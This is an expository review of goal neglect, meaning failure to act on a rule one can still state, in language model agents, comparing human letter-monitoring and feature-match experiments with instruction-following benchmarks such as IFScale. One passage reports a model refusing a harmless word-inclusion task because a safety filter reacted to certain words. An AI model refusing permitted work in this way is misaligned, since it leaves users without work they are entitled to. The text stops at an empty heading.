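# Goal Neglect in Language Model Agents Under Heavy Instruction Load

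## What it means for an agent to neglect an instruction

Goal neglect is a failure to act on a rule that one can still state, and it becomes more common as instructions grow more complex. The term comes from psychology. *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (Duncan, Emslie and colleagues, 1996) described it as the "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood". Language model agents, programs that carry out long tasks under written instructions, sometimes fail in a way that looks similar.

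Suppose a developer asks such an agent to repair a function that computes delivery dates for an online shop. The project has twelve rules. Some concern style, such as a maximum line length. Others concern procedure: run the tests before saving the work, add no new libraries, leave the database files alone, and write a line in the changelog for every change a customer might notice. The agent finds the bug, repairs it, runs the tests and reports that it has finished. It has followed eleven rules but has not added a line to the changelog. When the developer asks it to list the project's rules, the agent gives all twelve, including the one about the changelog.

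That rule is a side constraint: it governs how the agent may do the task, and removing it would not change the task's goal. Tests of whether the code works will not catch the breach. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a real patch for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The patch passed every test, but Django's guidelines require a particular command for checking true-or-false values, and the agent had used another. What kind of failure this was depends on whether the agent could have stated the guideline.

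### What the agent has before it

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. To produce each token, the model can draw only on what training has fixed in its parameters and on its context, which is the text preceding that token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens of context the model can handle at once.

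An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names an action such as opening a file or running a command. Ordinary software performs the action and appends the result to the context. The model writes its next call from this longer context. After many rounds, the original instructions may be a small part of a context that is mostly program code and command output.

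Rules enter an agent's context in several ways. Whoever runs the agent can put them in the system prompt, which comes before the user's request. In the coding tests in *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), for instance, the system prompt required the model to satisfy all user instructions throughout the conversation while keeping the code working. Coding agents also load standing instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, at the start of a session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers use these files to avoid restating their expectations each time. It is not unusual for a project to have a dozen rules. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 98.2% of projects' instruction sets contain at least one rule, and rules make up about half of the statements in the average set.

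Two kinds of load can therefore build up. Instruction load is how many rules are in force at once and how complex they are. Context load is how many tokens are in the model's context when it acts. A short prompt with a hundred rules has a high instruction load and a low context load, while a single rule followed by a day's worth of command output has the reverse.

### How a rule can go unmet

The missing changelog line has at least five possible explanations.

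The rule may be absent from the context because it was in a document that the agent never opened. It may also have been in the context earlier and since disappeared, for example through compaction, in which a short summary replaces the agent's long history. We call this disappearance rule loss.

An agent may fail to find a rule among the thousands of other lines in its context. It would then probably also leave the rule out if asked to list the rules.

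The agent may be able to state the rule and still not act on it. Only this is goal neglect in the strict sense.

The agent may decide that the rule doesn't apply, for example because it thinks no customer would notice a delivery date that moved by a day. Or it may set the rule aside for another aim, such as finishing quickly. In both cases the agent has considered the rule and decided, rightly or wrongly, not to follow it, and a written record of its reasoning may contain that decision.

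Dang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates cases where the instructions never reach an agent's context from other kinds of failure. They turned the contributor documentation of twelve open-source projects into 823 checkable rules and set agents 500 repair tasks, using four models in each of two agent frameworks. In one condition, they told agents where the rule documents were and instructed them to look there first. Agents tried to fetch a document in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any of the rules' text in 12.6%. In the other condition, they put the rules in a local file. Agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and almost all of its content then reached the context.

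Making the rules available to the agent raised average compliance only from 55.7% to 64.4% in one framework and from 58.2% to 67.0% in the other. This eliminated about a fifth of the breaches, but agents still failed to meet about a third of the applicable rules. Lack of access to the rules cannot explain most of the remaining breaches. They are not necessarily goal neglect, though, because a model may overlook a rule in a long list, and the longest list in the study had 167 rules. A breach in the finished work also doesn't show whether the agent considered the rule and thought it irrelevant.

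### Three tests for neglect

A failure counts as goal neglect here only if the agent knows the rule but does not follow it, and such failures become more frequent as load rises.

Experimenters usually test whether an agent knows its rules with a recall probe, a question asking it to restate them. Because the question directs the model to the rules, a correct answer shows that a rule was available, but not whether it influenced the agent's work. A probe in the middle of a task also reminds the agent of its rules. Experimenters can avoid this by questioning a copy of the session while the original continues.

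A breach counts as goal neglect only if it becomes more frequent as the instruction load rises. Without this test, almost any persistent breach would qualify. Voria and colleagues compared 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by coding agents in 268 projects with the instruction files in force at the time. Agents complied more often than not, but the rules fell sharply into two groups, those that agents followed consistently and those that they essentially never followed. If agents break a rule under every load, the problem is something other than load. The rule may be unclear, or it may conflict with a habit from training.

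Some evidence of that sort comes from a study by McMillan, cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026). In 1,650 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, the odds of compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions. McMillan reported this result as exploratory, so it still needs to be confirmed.

### Who checks, and how

Some rules are easy for a program to check. It can count characters per line, search for a forbidden word, or look through the record of an agent's commands to see whether the tests ran before the commit. The same response always gets the same verdict, but the program can still implement the rule poorly. Two engineers reviewed 150 of the checkers that Dang and colleagues had generated and accepted 87.2% of them.

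Other rules, such as keeping a friendly tone or writing for beginners, need judgment to check. Researchers usually have a second language model, called a judge model, decide whether a response meets these rules. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score the same responses. Changing the judge moved a tested model's score by 7.1 percentage points on average but hardly changed how the models ranked. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) tests judge models by comparing their verdict on each rule with a reference label of "yes", "partial" or "no".

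A judge model's leniency can grow with the number of rules, which distorts a comparison between light and heavy loads. Leniency that stayed the same at every load would do little harm to that comparison. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) scored the same kind of responses with a program and with a judge model. With five rules, the program found that 57.4% of responses met all of them, and the judge put the figure at 81.5%. With ten rules, the program's figure was 21.3% and the judge's was 65.7%. The judge's scores showed less than half of the decline that the program measured.

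### Per-rule and joint compliance

Those percentages are joint compliance, the share of responses that meet every rule. Per-rule compliance is the share of rules met across all responses. The two can differ widely. If each of four responses must follow ten rules and breaks exactly one, per-rule compliance is 90% and joint compliance is zero.

Users often care about joint compliance, which means following every rule in the same response. It falls as rules are added, even when load doesn't affect how reliably the model follows each one. If a model follows each rule with probability *p*, independently of the others, it follows all *n* rules with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per rule, a model follows all of ten rules in about 60% of its responses, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. At 99% per rule, it follows all of a hundred rules in about 37%.

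A joint score has to be compared with this independence baseline. The table makes this comparison for three models, using single prompts that contain all the rules.

| Model and study | Rules | Per-rule compliance | Baseline (*p*ⁿ) | Observed joint compliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, Zhong and colleagues | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5, Zhong and colleagues | 5 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
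| GPT-4o, Harada and colleagues | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o, Harada and colleagues | 10 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| o3-mini, high effort, Harada and colleagues | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort, Harada and colleagues | 10 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

On a set of programming-contest problems, GPT-5's joint score halves between one rule and five, while its per-rule compliance stays the same. The joint score falls only because there are more rules to break. GPT-4o, an older model, does get worse at the individual rules. If it had kept its single-rule compliance rate of 0.94, its expected joint score for ten rules would have been 0.54, but it scored 0.21. Per-rule compliance falls very little for o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem in text before answering.

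Harada and colleagues also tested the baseline directly on six models, using short writing tasks. They first multiplied the success rates that each rule had when it was the only one in the prompt. At ten rules, this product differed from the observed joint score by 0.34 on average. When they instead multiplied each rule's success rate alongside the other nine, the error fell to 0.02. Failures in these tasks were therefore nearly independent of one another, but the failure rate on each rule changed when the other rules were present.

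Independence does not always hold so well. In the part of Xu and colleagues' benchmark that programs check, per-rule compliance averaged between 33% and 40% on tasks with one to three rules. If compliance with each rule were independent, models would meet all three rules in at most 6% of tasks, but they did so in 12.5%. Averaging strong models with weak ones accounts for part of the excess, because the strong ones supply most of the complete successes.

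Falling per-rule compliance, then, can show that load does harm, which a falling joint score cannot, but only if the rules in the long lists are no harder than those in the short ones. This condition is easy to violate. In *VCIFBench* (2026), a test of instructions about videos, Gemini 3 Pro did better with five rules than with four. The four-rule prompts had more of the difficult rules about what happens in the video, and the five-rule prompts had more rules about format and style. If the longer lists had contained more of the difficult rules instead, the result would have looked like an effect of load.

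Even when a rule stays the same, adding other rules can make it harder to follow, so a drop in compliance isn't necessarily neglect. Harada and colleagues asked for Python code with no line longer than 79 characters. When this was the only rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it in 97% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 99%. With five other rules added, those rates fell to 2% and 20%. But two of the added rules required a licence notice and a written description of every function, which add lines of prose that must also fit the limit. Kutomanov (2026) argues in *Instruction Capacity* that such data cannot separate the model's limits from the added difficulty of the joint task.

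Kutomanov's remedy is a task in which each rule governs only its own part of the answer. The model copies a meaningless text and replaces certain words with others, one rule per word, so adding a rule does not change how hard the others are. The model's failures may still be related, but any such link arises in the model and is part of what the experiment measures. GPT-4o mini could hold about 37 or 38 of these rules before its share of correct replacements fell below 95%. This is a decline under load with rules of equal difficulty, but a wrong word does not show whether the model could have stated the rule behind it, so the result needs a recall probe before it can count as goal neglect.

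## Goal neglect in human experiments

Experiments on people have paired a recall probe with a change in load since the early 1990s. Before then, doctors knew of goal neglect mainly from chance observations of patients with frontal lobe damage. Baddeley and Duncan, in *The central executive component of working memory*, mention a patient who was given scissors and string but told not to cut yet. He began cutting at once, and when someone pointed out the mistake, he carried on, saying "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it." To study such behaviour, psychologists needed a task that produced it regularly, including in healthy people.

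### The letter-monitoring task

*Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure* (Biondo, 2017) traces the term goal neglect to a task called letter monitoring. Each trial begins with the words WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT on a screen. Thirteen pairs of characters then appear one after another, each for a fifth of a second, with a gap of the same length between pairs. Some pairs are letters and others are digits. The participant reads aloud the letters on the indicated side and ignores the digits.

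After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign flashes in the centre. A plus means the participant should watch the right side from then on, and a minus means the left. On half of the trials the participant has to switch sides, and on the other half they stay on the same side. Two pairs of letters follow the sign, so a participant who ignores it on a switch trial reads out two wrong letters.

Baddeley and Duncan gave this task to 90 adults aged 29 to 47. They scored the trials in groups of four, and a participant passed a group by getting at least one switch trial and one stay trial right. In the first twelve trials, 73 people passed at least two of the three groups, and 15 passed none. All 15 ignored the sign, and 14 of them stayed on the side where they had started.

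These people remembered the rule. After a practice trial, the experimenters asked each participant what to do on seeing a plus and a minus, and they repeated the practice until the participant answered correctly. A sheet with the word MINUS lay on the left of the table throughout, and one with PLUS lay on the right. After the first twelve trials the experimenters asked again, and all 90 participants stated the rule correctly.

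The sign might still have come too fast for some people to act on. To find out, the experimenters asked half of the participants, after every trial in the next block, which sign they had seen, which side they had watched and whether they had been right. Seven of the 15 soon began to follow the sign and kept following it for the rest of the task. Improvement was greater among those who answered these questions, but also occurred among those who had only restated the rule between blocks.

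In a later group of 41 people aged 60 to 70, the experimenters pointed out each mistake in the third block. Everyone who had been failing then began to pass, which showed that they could follow the sign once someone drew their attention to it.

Without such help, people who did not pick up the rule early rarely did so later. Of the 90 adults, 67% passed the first group of trials. Of those who failed it, 47% passed the second, but only 6% of those still failing passed the third. After the questions at the end of the block, the pass rate among those still failing rose to 40%.

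### Who neglects, and when

Baddeley and Duncan also tested seven patients with head injuries largely confined to the frontal lobes, and five of them failed the first block. Arabacı, Cakir and Parris (2024), in *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*, applied magnetic pulses to part of the left frontal lobe in 26 healthy young adults. They found less neglect after real stimulation than after a sham procedure when they controlled for age and reasoning ability.

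Among healthy people, neglect is most common in those with low fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Researchers in this field usually measure it with Cattell's Culture Fair test, a set of puzzles made of shapes. In the group of 90, almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below the population average failed, and nobody who scored more than one standard deviation above it did. Few people scored at either extreme, so the overall correlation between failing and making errors on the Culture Fair was only 0.38. In the older group, that correlation was 0.54, while the correlation between neglect and vocabulary was only 0.05, so poor command of language doesn't explain why these people failed to follow a verbal instruction.

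The link with intelligence is harder to find in samples of young people. Elisa, Balaguer-Ballester and Parris (2016), in *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, tested 66 young adults and found no significant correlation between IQ and letter-monitoring scores, though self-reported inattention did predict neglect. They suggest that their sample may have varied too little in IQ to show the link.

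Duncan and colleagues name three conditions that bring on neglect: a new task, weak feedback about errors, and several requirements at once. Baddeley and Duncan had tested the last of these by adding a second task to letter monitoring. Dots occasionally appeared above or below the characters, and participants had to press one of two keys in response. Participants missed an average of 3.17 of the early dots in the first block when the experimenters explained the dot task before the letter task, and 6.61 when they explained it afterwards. Everyone could state the dot rule after the experiment, and everyone began responding to the dots once told they had been missing them. However, the groups were small, and the order of explanation made no difference to neglect of the plus and minus signs.

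### Rules that no trial called for

Adding a task gives people both more rules to learn and more to do at each moment. In 2008 Duncan's group separated these two demands with an experiment called the feature-match task, which *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes in detail.

In this task, two digits appear on a screen, each with a coloured shape around it. If the shapes match in only colour or only form, the participant presses a key on the side of the larger digit. If they match in both or neither, the participant does nothing. In a typical case of neglect, the participant also presses a key when the shapes match in both, throughout the task.

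One group of participants learned only these rules. The other group also learned and practised a rule for digits without shapes: add them up and say the total. Before the main trials, the experimenters told this group that no such digits would appear, and none did. Both groups then did the same trials, but neglect was much more common in the group that had learned the extra rule. As in letter monitoring, people often remembered the rules they had neglected.

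Since the trials were identical, the difference must come from what the participants had learned beforehand, not from how much they had to do at any moment. Biondo reports that other researchers have since found the same effect in children. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* describes a related result in which participants missed more targets after learning four rules than after learning two, although they used only one rule at a time.

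Another experiment from 2008 varied when people received their instructions. Participants did one block with letters and one with numbers. Those who heard both sets of instructions at the start neglected the second side cue more often than those who heard each set just before its block.

Duncan's group explained these results with what they called a task model, a mental structure that controls what people do. People assemble it from rules and facts as they listen to instructions. Its capacity is limited, so as it fills up, the rules compete for a place in it, and some end up too weak to guide behaviour, even though the person can still recall them when asked. A rule stays in the task model even when the person knows it will not be needed. On this account, the total complexity of the instructions determines how much people neglect.

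Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues (2017) did not find this effect in *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed*, which gave the letter-monitoring task to 243 people in three experiments. Some learned the usual three rules, and others learned one or two more, such as ignoring lower-case letters. The extra rules did not significantly affect neglect in younger or older adults. Among the older adults, slow reaction times predicted neglect, but fluid intelligence did not. In a fourth experiment, showing the characters faster increased neglect in older adults, which suggests that the demands of performing the task do matter when it is this fast.

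Iveson and colleagues suggest that the 2008 participants had trouble because they had to keep two similar sets of rules apart, not because they had more rules. The rules Iveson's team added only lengthened a single set. Adding one or two rules may also be too small a change to have a measurable effect.

### Neglect and ordinary memory tests

The task model may be a form of working memory, the store that holds information while a person uses it. If so, ordinary tests of working memory might measure the same limit. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* with 88 people aged 19 to 65. Participants learned five rules for responding to pictures of animals and five for coloured shapes. The experimenters corrected them until they could state every rule, then scored how often they followed each one and called this score rule working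 memory. The table shows how rule working memory and four standard tests correlated with Culture Fair scores.

| Test | What participants did | Correlation with Culture Fair |
|---|---|---:|
| Rule working memory | Responded to pictures according to new rules | 0.57 |
| Spatial span | Touched a series of blocks in the order shown | 0.45 |
| Digit span | Repeated a list of digits | 0.38 |
| Visual short-term memory | Judged whether a dot had kept its colour | 0.36 |
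| Operation span | Checked sums while memorising words | 0.35 |

The correlation was significantly higher for rule working memory than for three of the other tests, but not significantly higher than for spatial span. Following new rules therefore seems to depend on something that tests that use lists of digits or words measure less well.

In the same data, Duncan and colleagues counted a rule as neglected if a person responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for it. By that standard, people neglected 28% of the rules, and in 65% of those cases they still described the rule correctly at the end. People therefore neglected about 18% of all rules despite knowing them. In the remaining cases of neglect, they may have forgotten the rule. Excluding every rule that a person could not describe did not change the correlation between neglect and fluid intelligence.

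Participants neglected the second of the five rules most often (42%) and the last one least often (19%). This differs from the dot experiment, which had suggested that people are most likely to neglect the rules explained last.

### Dividing a task into parts

If the 2008 account is right, an extra rule should do the same harm whichever part of a task it belongs to. Bhandari and Duncan tested this in two experiments, with 32 and 48 adults aged between 38 and 69. Each person learned four tasks, each with two sub-tasks that had different pictures and rules. For example, one task mixed vehicle trials and book trials in random order.

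In the simple form of the vehicle sub-task, the screen shows a motorbike with two letters below it, and the participant touches the lower-case letter. On a quarter of the trials, a dot appears under that letter, and the participant must touch the dot instead. Bhandari and Duncan called these critical trials and expected them to show neglect most clearly.

The complex form has four vehicles, with a car and a motorbike on each side. A minus or plus sign in the centre tells the participant whether to look left or right. The participant picks the motorbike on that side and then decides between letter and dot by the same rule as before. Bhandari and Duncan scored the letter-or-dot decision separately, even when someone had picked the wrong vehicle, so errors in the added steps could not lower the score. People got about 98% of the added steps right.

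The most informative comparison is between two arrangements with the same total complexity, each with one simple sub-task and one complex one. Over both experiments, accuracy on critical trials was 92.4% in the simple sub-task and 82.8% in the complex one. People got half or fewer of the critical decisions right in 3% of simple sub-tasks and 12% of complex ones. Making the *other* sub-task more complex had no significant effect on critical trials. It had a small effect on ordinary trials in the pooled data, so the sub-tasks were not completely separate.

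The extra rules again impaired performance even when participants did not need them. In some blocks, half of the trials from a complex sub-task showed a single picture, so participants had nothing to choose before the final decision. In the first experiment, accuracy on critical trials did not differ significantly between these simplified displays (84.0%) and the full ones (81.4%). Participants also had up to 20 seconds for each response, so the slow processing that Iveson and colleagues found to matter in letter monitoring is unlikely to explain neglect here.

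#### What people did instead

In 78 cases across the two experiments, a participant got half or fewer of the critical decisions in a sub-task right. All participants had recited the rules without error before starting. The experimenters asked for the rules again at the end, and faulty recall could explain 32 of the 78 cases. Bhandari and Duncan excluded these from their accuracy comparisons.

In 17 of the 78 cases, people mainly ignored the special symbol and treated critical trials as ordinary ones. More often, they confused the symbols or gave a response that belonged to another sub-task. So a person who knows a rule may fail to follow it either by ignoring it or by acting on the wrong rule.

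The recall questions were also easier than the task in one respect. For the vehicles, the experimenter asked what to do on seeing a dot below the lower-case letter, but during the trials participants had to notice the dot for themselves. Bhandari and Duncan consider the possibility that mentioning such a cue in the question helps people retrieve a rule that they could not retrieve during the task.

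#### How the parts form

The second experiment tested whether the order of the instructions had created the separation. Half of the participants heard all the rules for one sub-task and then all the rules for the other. The rest heard the rules interleaved: the first step for both sub-tasks, then the second step for both, and so on. The two groups performed alike. When people in the interleaved group recited the rules, they often regrouped them by sub-task unprompted. The structure of the task seems to have mattered more than the order of the instructions.

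Bhandari and Duncan then looked at how the failures developed. People who went on to fail initially chose correctly about 40% of the time and made what became their usual mistake about as often. Over roughly the first ten critical trials, the correct choice almost disappeared and the mistake became habitual. Their low accuracy later on is expected, because the analysis covered only people who failed. Their mixed early choices are more informative, because they suggest that the correct rule was still competing with others when the task began.

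This led to a revised account in 2014. In the 2008 version, rules drop out of the task model as it fills up with instructions. In the revised version, the difficulty comes when people first use the instructions. At each decision they must pick out the few rules that matter and set the rest aside, which is easier if the task divides into separate parts, or chunks. For example, people can easily set aside rules about books while looking at a motorbike, but they find it harder to set aside the rules for choosing the motorbike while deciding where to touch, because choosing it and deciding where to touch belong to the same piece of work.

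The revised account can also explain the feature-match result, since the unused rule about adding concerned the same digits as the other rules. It fits the findings of Iveson and colleagues less well, because their extra rules belonged to the same task as the plus and minus signs and so should have increased neglect.

Some neglect starts later in a task. Biondo analysed when errors occurred and concluded that early errors fit a faulty model of the task, while later ones look more like lapses in monitoring. People made more errors, and made them later, when they had practised for a long time and the relevant rule seldom applied.

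### Predictions for language models

Unlike these participants, a language model usually has the full text of its instructions in its context throughout the task. The closest human parallel is the case in which two sheets marked PLUS and MINUS lay in view while 15 people ignored the signs. If models neglect rules as people do, four results should follow.

Models should still be able to report the rules they break. An experimenter would have to check this for each broken rule in each run, because a sizeable share of apparent neglect in people involved faulty recall. The probe should ask for the rules in general terms, since a question such as "What must you do when a customer would notice the change?" already contains the trigger for the changelog rule.

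Adding rules to a prompt should reduce a model's compliance with the other rules, even when the added ones never apply. To test this, an experimenter could give a model the same task with and without the extra rules, and state in the prompt that the extra rules will not be needed. The version without them should contain neutral text of the same length, so that the effect of more instructions is not confused with the effect of a longer prompt.

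Goal neglect should depend less on how hard the task is at the moment of acting than on how complex the instructions are. The human evidence for this is mixed, including Biondo's own experiments, in which added difficulty during the task seemed to increase neglect only when it was closely tied to the event that calls for the rule. A test on models should therefore vary the difficulty of the work and the number of rules separately.

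Finally, adding rules for one part of a task should do little to reduce compliance with the rules for another. An experimenter could test this by adding the same number of rules either to the part being scored or to a clearly separate part, and comparing how much compliance on the scored part drops. Bhandari and Duncan's participants kept the rules for vehicles and books separate even though each person handled both. If models can do the same, giving each part to its own subagent would help little where the parts are already distinct. The rules most at risk would be those that govern the same piece of work and can't be divided among subagents.

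## Hundreds of rules in a single prompt

Language models can receive hundreds of rules in one prompt, compared with the ten that Duncan and colleagues gave people to learn in 2012. Several groups have measured how many of these rules models follow. In most of these tests, all the rules apply to the same piece of text, the arrangement that gave Bhandari and Duncan's participants the most trouble.

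### Required words in a business report

The best-known of these tests, IFScale, dates from July 2025. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words. Each rule read "Include the exact word", followed by one of the words. The words came from annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. The team removed near-synonyms and kept the 500 words that a small model was least likely to produce unprompted. They raised the number of words in steps of ten and ran each model five times at every step. If a model refused, wrote incoherent text or merely listed the words, it had to try again.

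A program searched each report for the exact words. The scores are the share of individual rules followed. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9% of the words when there were 500. The table gives July 2025 scores for seven of the models and the shape of decline that Jaroslawicz and colleagues assigned to each.

| Model | Shape of decline | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
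| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Threshold | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high effort | Threshold | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Linear | 100% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Linear | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | Exponential | 94.0% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Exponential | 98.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Exponential | 100% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

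In a threshold decline, the model is almost perfect up to some load, then gets worse and less predictable. A linear decline is steady, and an exponential one drops steeply, then levels off between 7% and 15%. Threshold and linear declines are not sharply distinct. GPT-4.1 lost less than three points between 10 and 100 words and 21 points over the next 150, so its decline also began after a plateau.

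Claude 3.5 Haiku included about the same number of required words at every load: 39 out of 50, 43 out of 100, and about 42 out of both 250 and 500. The exponential drop in its percentage score came only from the growing list. It also took around ten seconds to respond at every load, so its reports probably stayed about the same length, which would limit how many unusual words they could include.

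Report length may have limited stronger models too. With 500 required words, o3 wrote reports of only about 1,500 tokens, so about every third word would have had to come from the list to include them all. OpenAI's o4-mini included about 217 of 250 required words but only 172 of 500, and its average response time fell from 436 seconds to 29, apparently because it reasoned far less about the longer list.

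When a word was missing, the program checked whether the report contained a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability". At low loads, many models altered words about as often as they left them out. With 500 required words, GPT-4.1 left out more than five words for each one it altered, and Llama 4 Scout left out 35. Most models still wrote coherent reports, although o3 and o4-mini fell below the minimum score for coherence. Most therefore kept to the main goal and dropped side constraints, which is consistent with goal neglect. But the same result would appear if models left words out to keep the report readable.

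### The same test on models of 2026

The scores from 2025 are out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a May 2026 rerun by Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI agents. Arize first repeated the test on three of the original models and got similar curves, with differences of up to about ten points at 500 words. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000.

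GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at loads up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. These results come from a small number of runs, with 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro across all loads.

Some failures at these loads had little to do with losing track of words. Claude often refused the task, which Arize attributes to a safety filter that reacts to combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Removing dangerous words from the vocabulary reduced the refusals but did not eliminate them. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes recognized the requirement but stopped partway, replying that it could not fit thousands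 of exact terms into a coherent report within its response limits.

### Rules of different kinds

The same models do much worse when the rules are of different kinds. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts with one to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types, and used a program to check every rule. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, includes three required words, avoids the letter "e" and uses no word longer than eight letters.

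In these results from August 2026, GPT-5.5 was the strongest model, but it followed every rule in fewer than half of its responses once a prompt had seven rules. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Average per-rule compliance fell from about 71% with one rule to 41% with eight. The rules in the longer lists were no harder when given alone, so adding rules made models worse at following each one.

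Missing answer tags also explain part of the low average. Vasileva asked models to put their answers between tags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47% of responses. When the tags were missing, the program scored the whole response, including any reasoning the model had written before its answer.

GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words in a text but can't reliably follow seven mixed rules. A model meets a word requirement once it writes the word, but any sentence can break a rule such as making each sentence longer than the last. Vasileva found that as the lists grew, compliance fell most for rules that a model must track as it writes, and hardly fell for those that needed only a yes-or-no decision. With each added rule, compliance with rules about structure fell by twice as large a share of its starting level as compliance with rules about individual words.

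When the mix of rules stays the same, however, their number predicts joint compliance well. Harada and colleagues showed this in September 2025 with an equation that contains nothing about which rules a prompt has:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *bn*

Here *P* is joint compliance, *n* is the number of rules, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the model's results. On the writing tasks, an equation fitted to prompts with up to nine rules predicted joint compliance with ten rules with an average error of three percentage points. When the equation was fitted only to prompts with one to five rules, the error was 15 points. The method probably works because prompts of every length drew on the same 15 types of rule.

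#### Multiplying GPT-4o's success rates

Harada and colleagues also published GPT-4o's success rate for each of the 15 types of rule on its own, from 62% for using a specific character a set number of times to 100% for adding a title. If the rules did not affect one another, the chance of following all ten rules in a prompt would be the product of their individual rates. That would be between 21% and 70%, depending on which ten types are in the prompt, and about 34% for ten rules of typical difficulty.

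The same version of GPT-4o, tested on the same set of rules, followed all ten in 21% of responses. That is the rate expected if every prompt had contained the ten hardest rules, but the prompts contained various mixtures, so the load does seem to have lowered GPT-4o's compliance. The estimate of 0.34 is rough because there were only 216 single-rule prompts for all 15 types. The judge model's score of 0.657 is close to the top of the range and would have hidden the effect.

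The expected value of 0.54 is probably too high because it is based on GPT-4o's average single-rule score of 0.94. The 15 types average only 0.90, which suggests that the single-rule prompts contained more of the easy types.

Every six-rule prompt in the coding test contained the same six rules, so the product of the individual compliance rates can be compared exactly with joint compliance. GPT-4o's rates were 100% for three of the rules, 99.2% for comparing values correctly, 86.8% for line length and 79.4% for variable name length. These multiply to 0.68, the same as its measured joint compliance, so load had no visible effect on GPT-4o in this test.

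Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the reverse pattern. It followed all ten writing rules in 48% of responses, more than twice GPT-4o's figure, but all six coding rules in only 1%, mainly because its lines of code became too long. How well a model follows one set of rules is therefore weak evidence of how well it will follow another. Across the models, adding rules had little effect on the share of programs that passed their tests.

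#### Eighty rules and more

Eliav (2026) tested much longer lists of rules checked by a program. According to Kutomanov's review of the field, Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules, varying the list's format and whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. By 80 rules, almost every response from every model broke at least one rule, regardless of format or placement.

This result may not be as bad as it sounds. If a model followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all 80 rules only 1.7% of the time, so one would need the per-rule scores to detect a decline.

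### Rules of equal difficulty

Kutomanov's word-replacement task, published in October 2026, avoids such mixtures. A typical rule is "lake -> stone", and the text is a string of unrelated nouns. Each noun has one syllable and is a single token for the model. No replacement word appears in the original text or triggers another rule. The rules are about equally demanding, so the number of rules can measure load. This would not work if the rules included both a ban on commas and an exact character count.

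The only model measured so far is GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. It received 2,958 tasks with between one and 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. These contained 642,430 words to replace. Kutomanov then fitted an equation for the probability *π* that a given replacement is correct:

ln(*π* / (1 − *π*)) = *α* + *G*(*v*, *s*) + *P*(*p*) + *M*(*m*) + *R*(*r*) + *b*

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, in logits. Zero logits means a 50% chance, and about three means 95%. The constant *α* is the log-odds under the easiest conditions, and *b* allows some tasks to be harder than others. The remaining terms are penalties for the length of the text (*v*), how far into the answer the word comes (*s*), the density of replacements (*p*), the number of rules (*m*) and the rule's place in the list (*r*). Density is the share of distinct words in the text that have a rule.

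Density, the share of words that had to be replaced, mattered much more than the number of rules. Each doubling of the number of rules lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by 0.43, which cuts the odds by about a third. Going from one rule to 128 therefore lowered the log-odds by about three, while going from very few replacements to replacing every word lowered them by more than nine. For example, GPT-4o mini made about half of the replacements correctly when eight rules covered all eight distinct words in a text. When eight rules applied to a text with 64 distinct words, it made almost all of them correctly.

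For GPT-4o mini, how often the task called for a rule mattered more than how many rules there were. In people, by contrast, Duncan's group found that the total complexity of the instructions seemed to matter more than how much they had to do at each moment.

#### How the capacity is calculated

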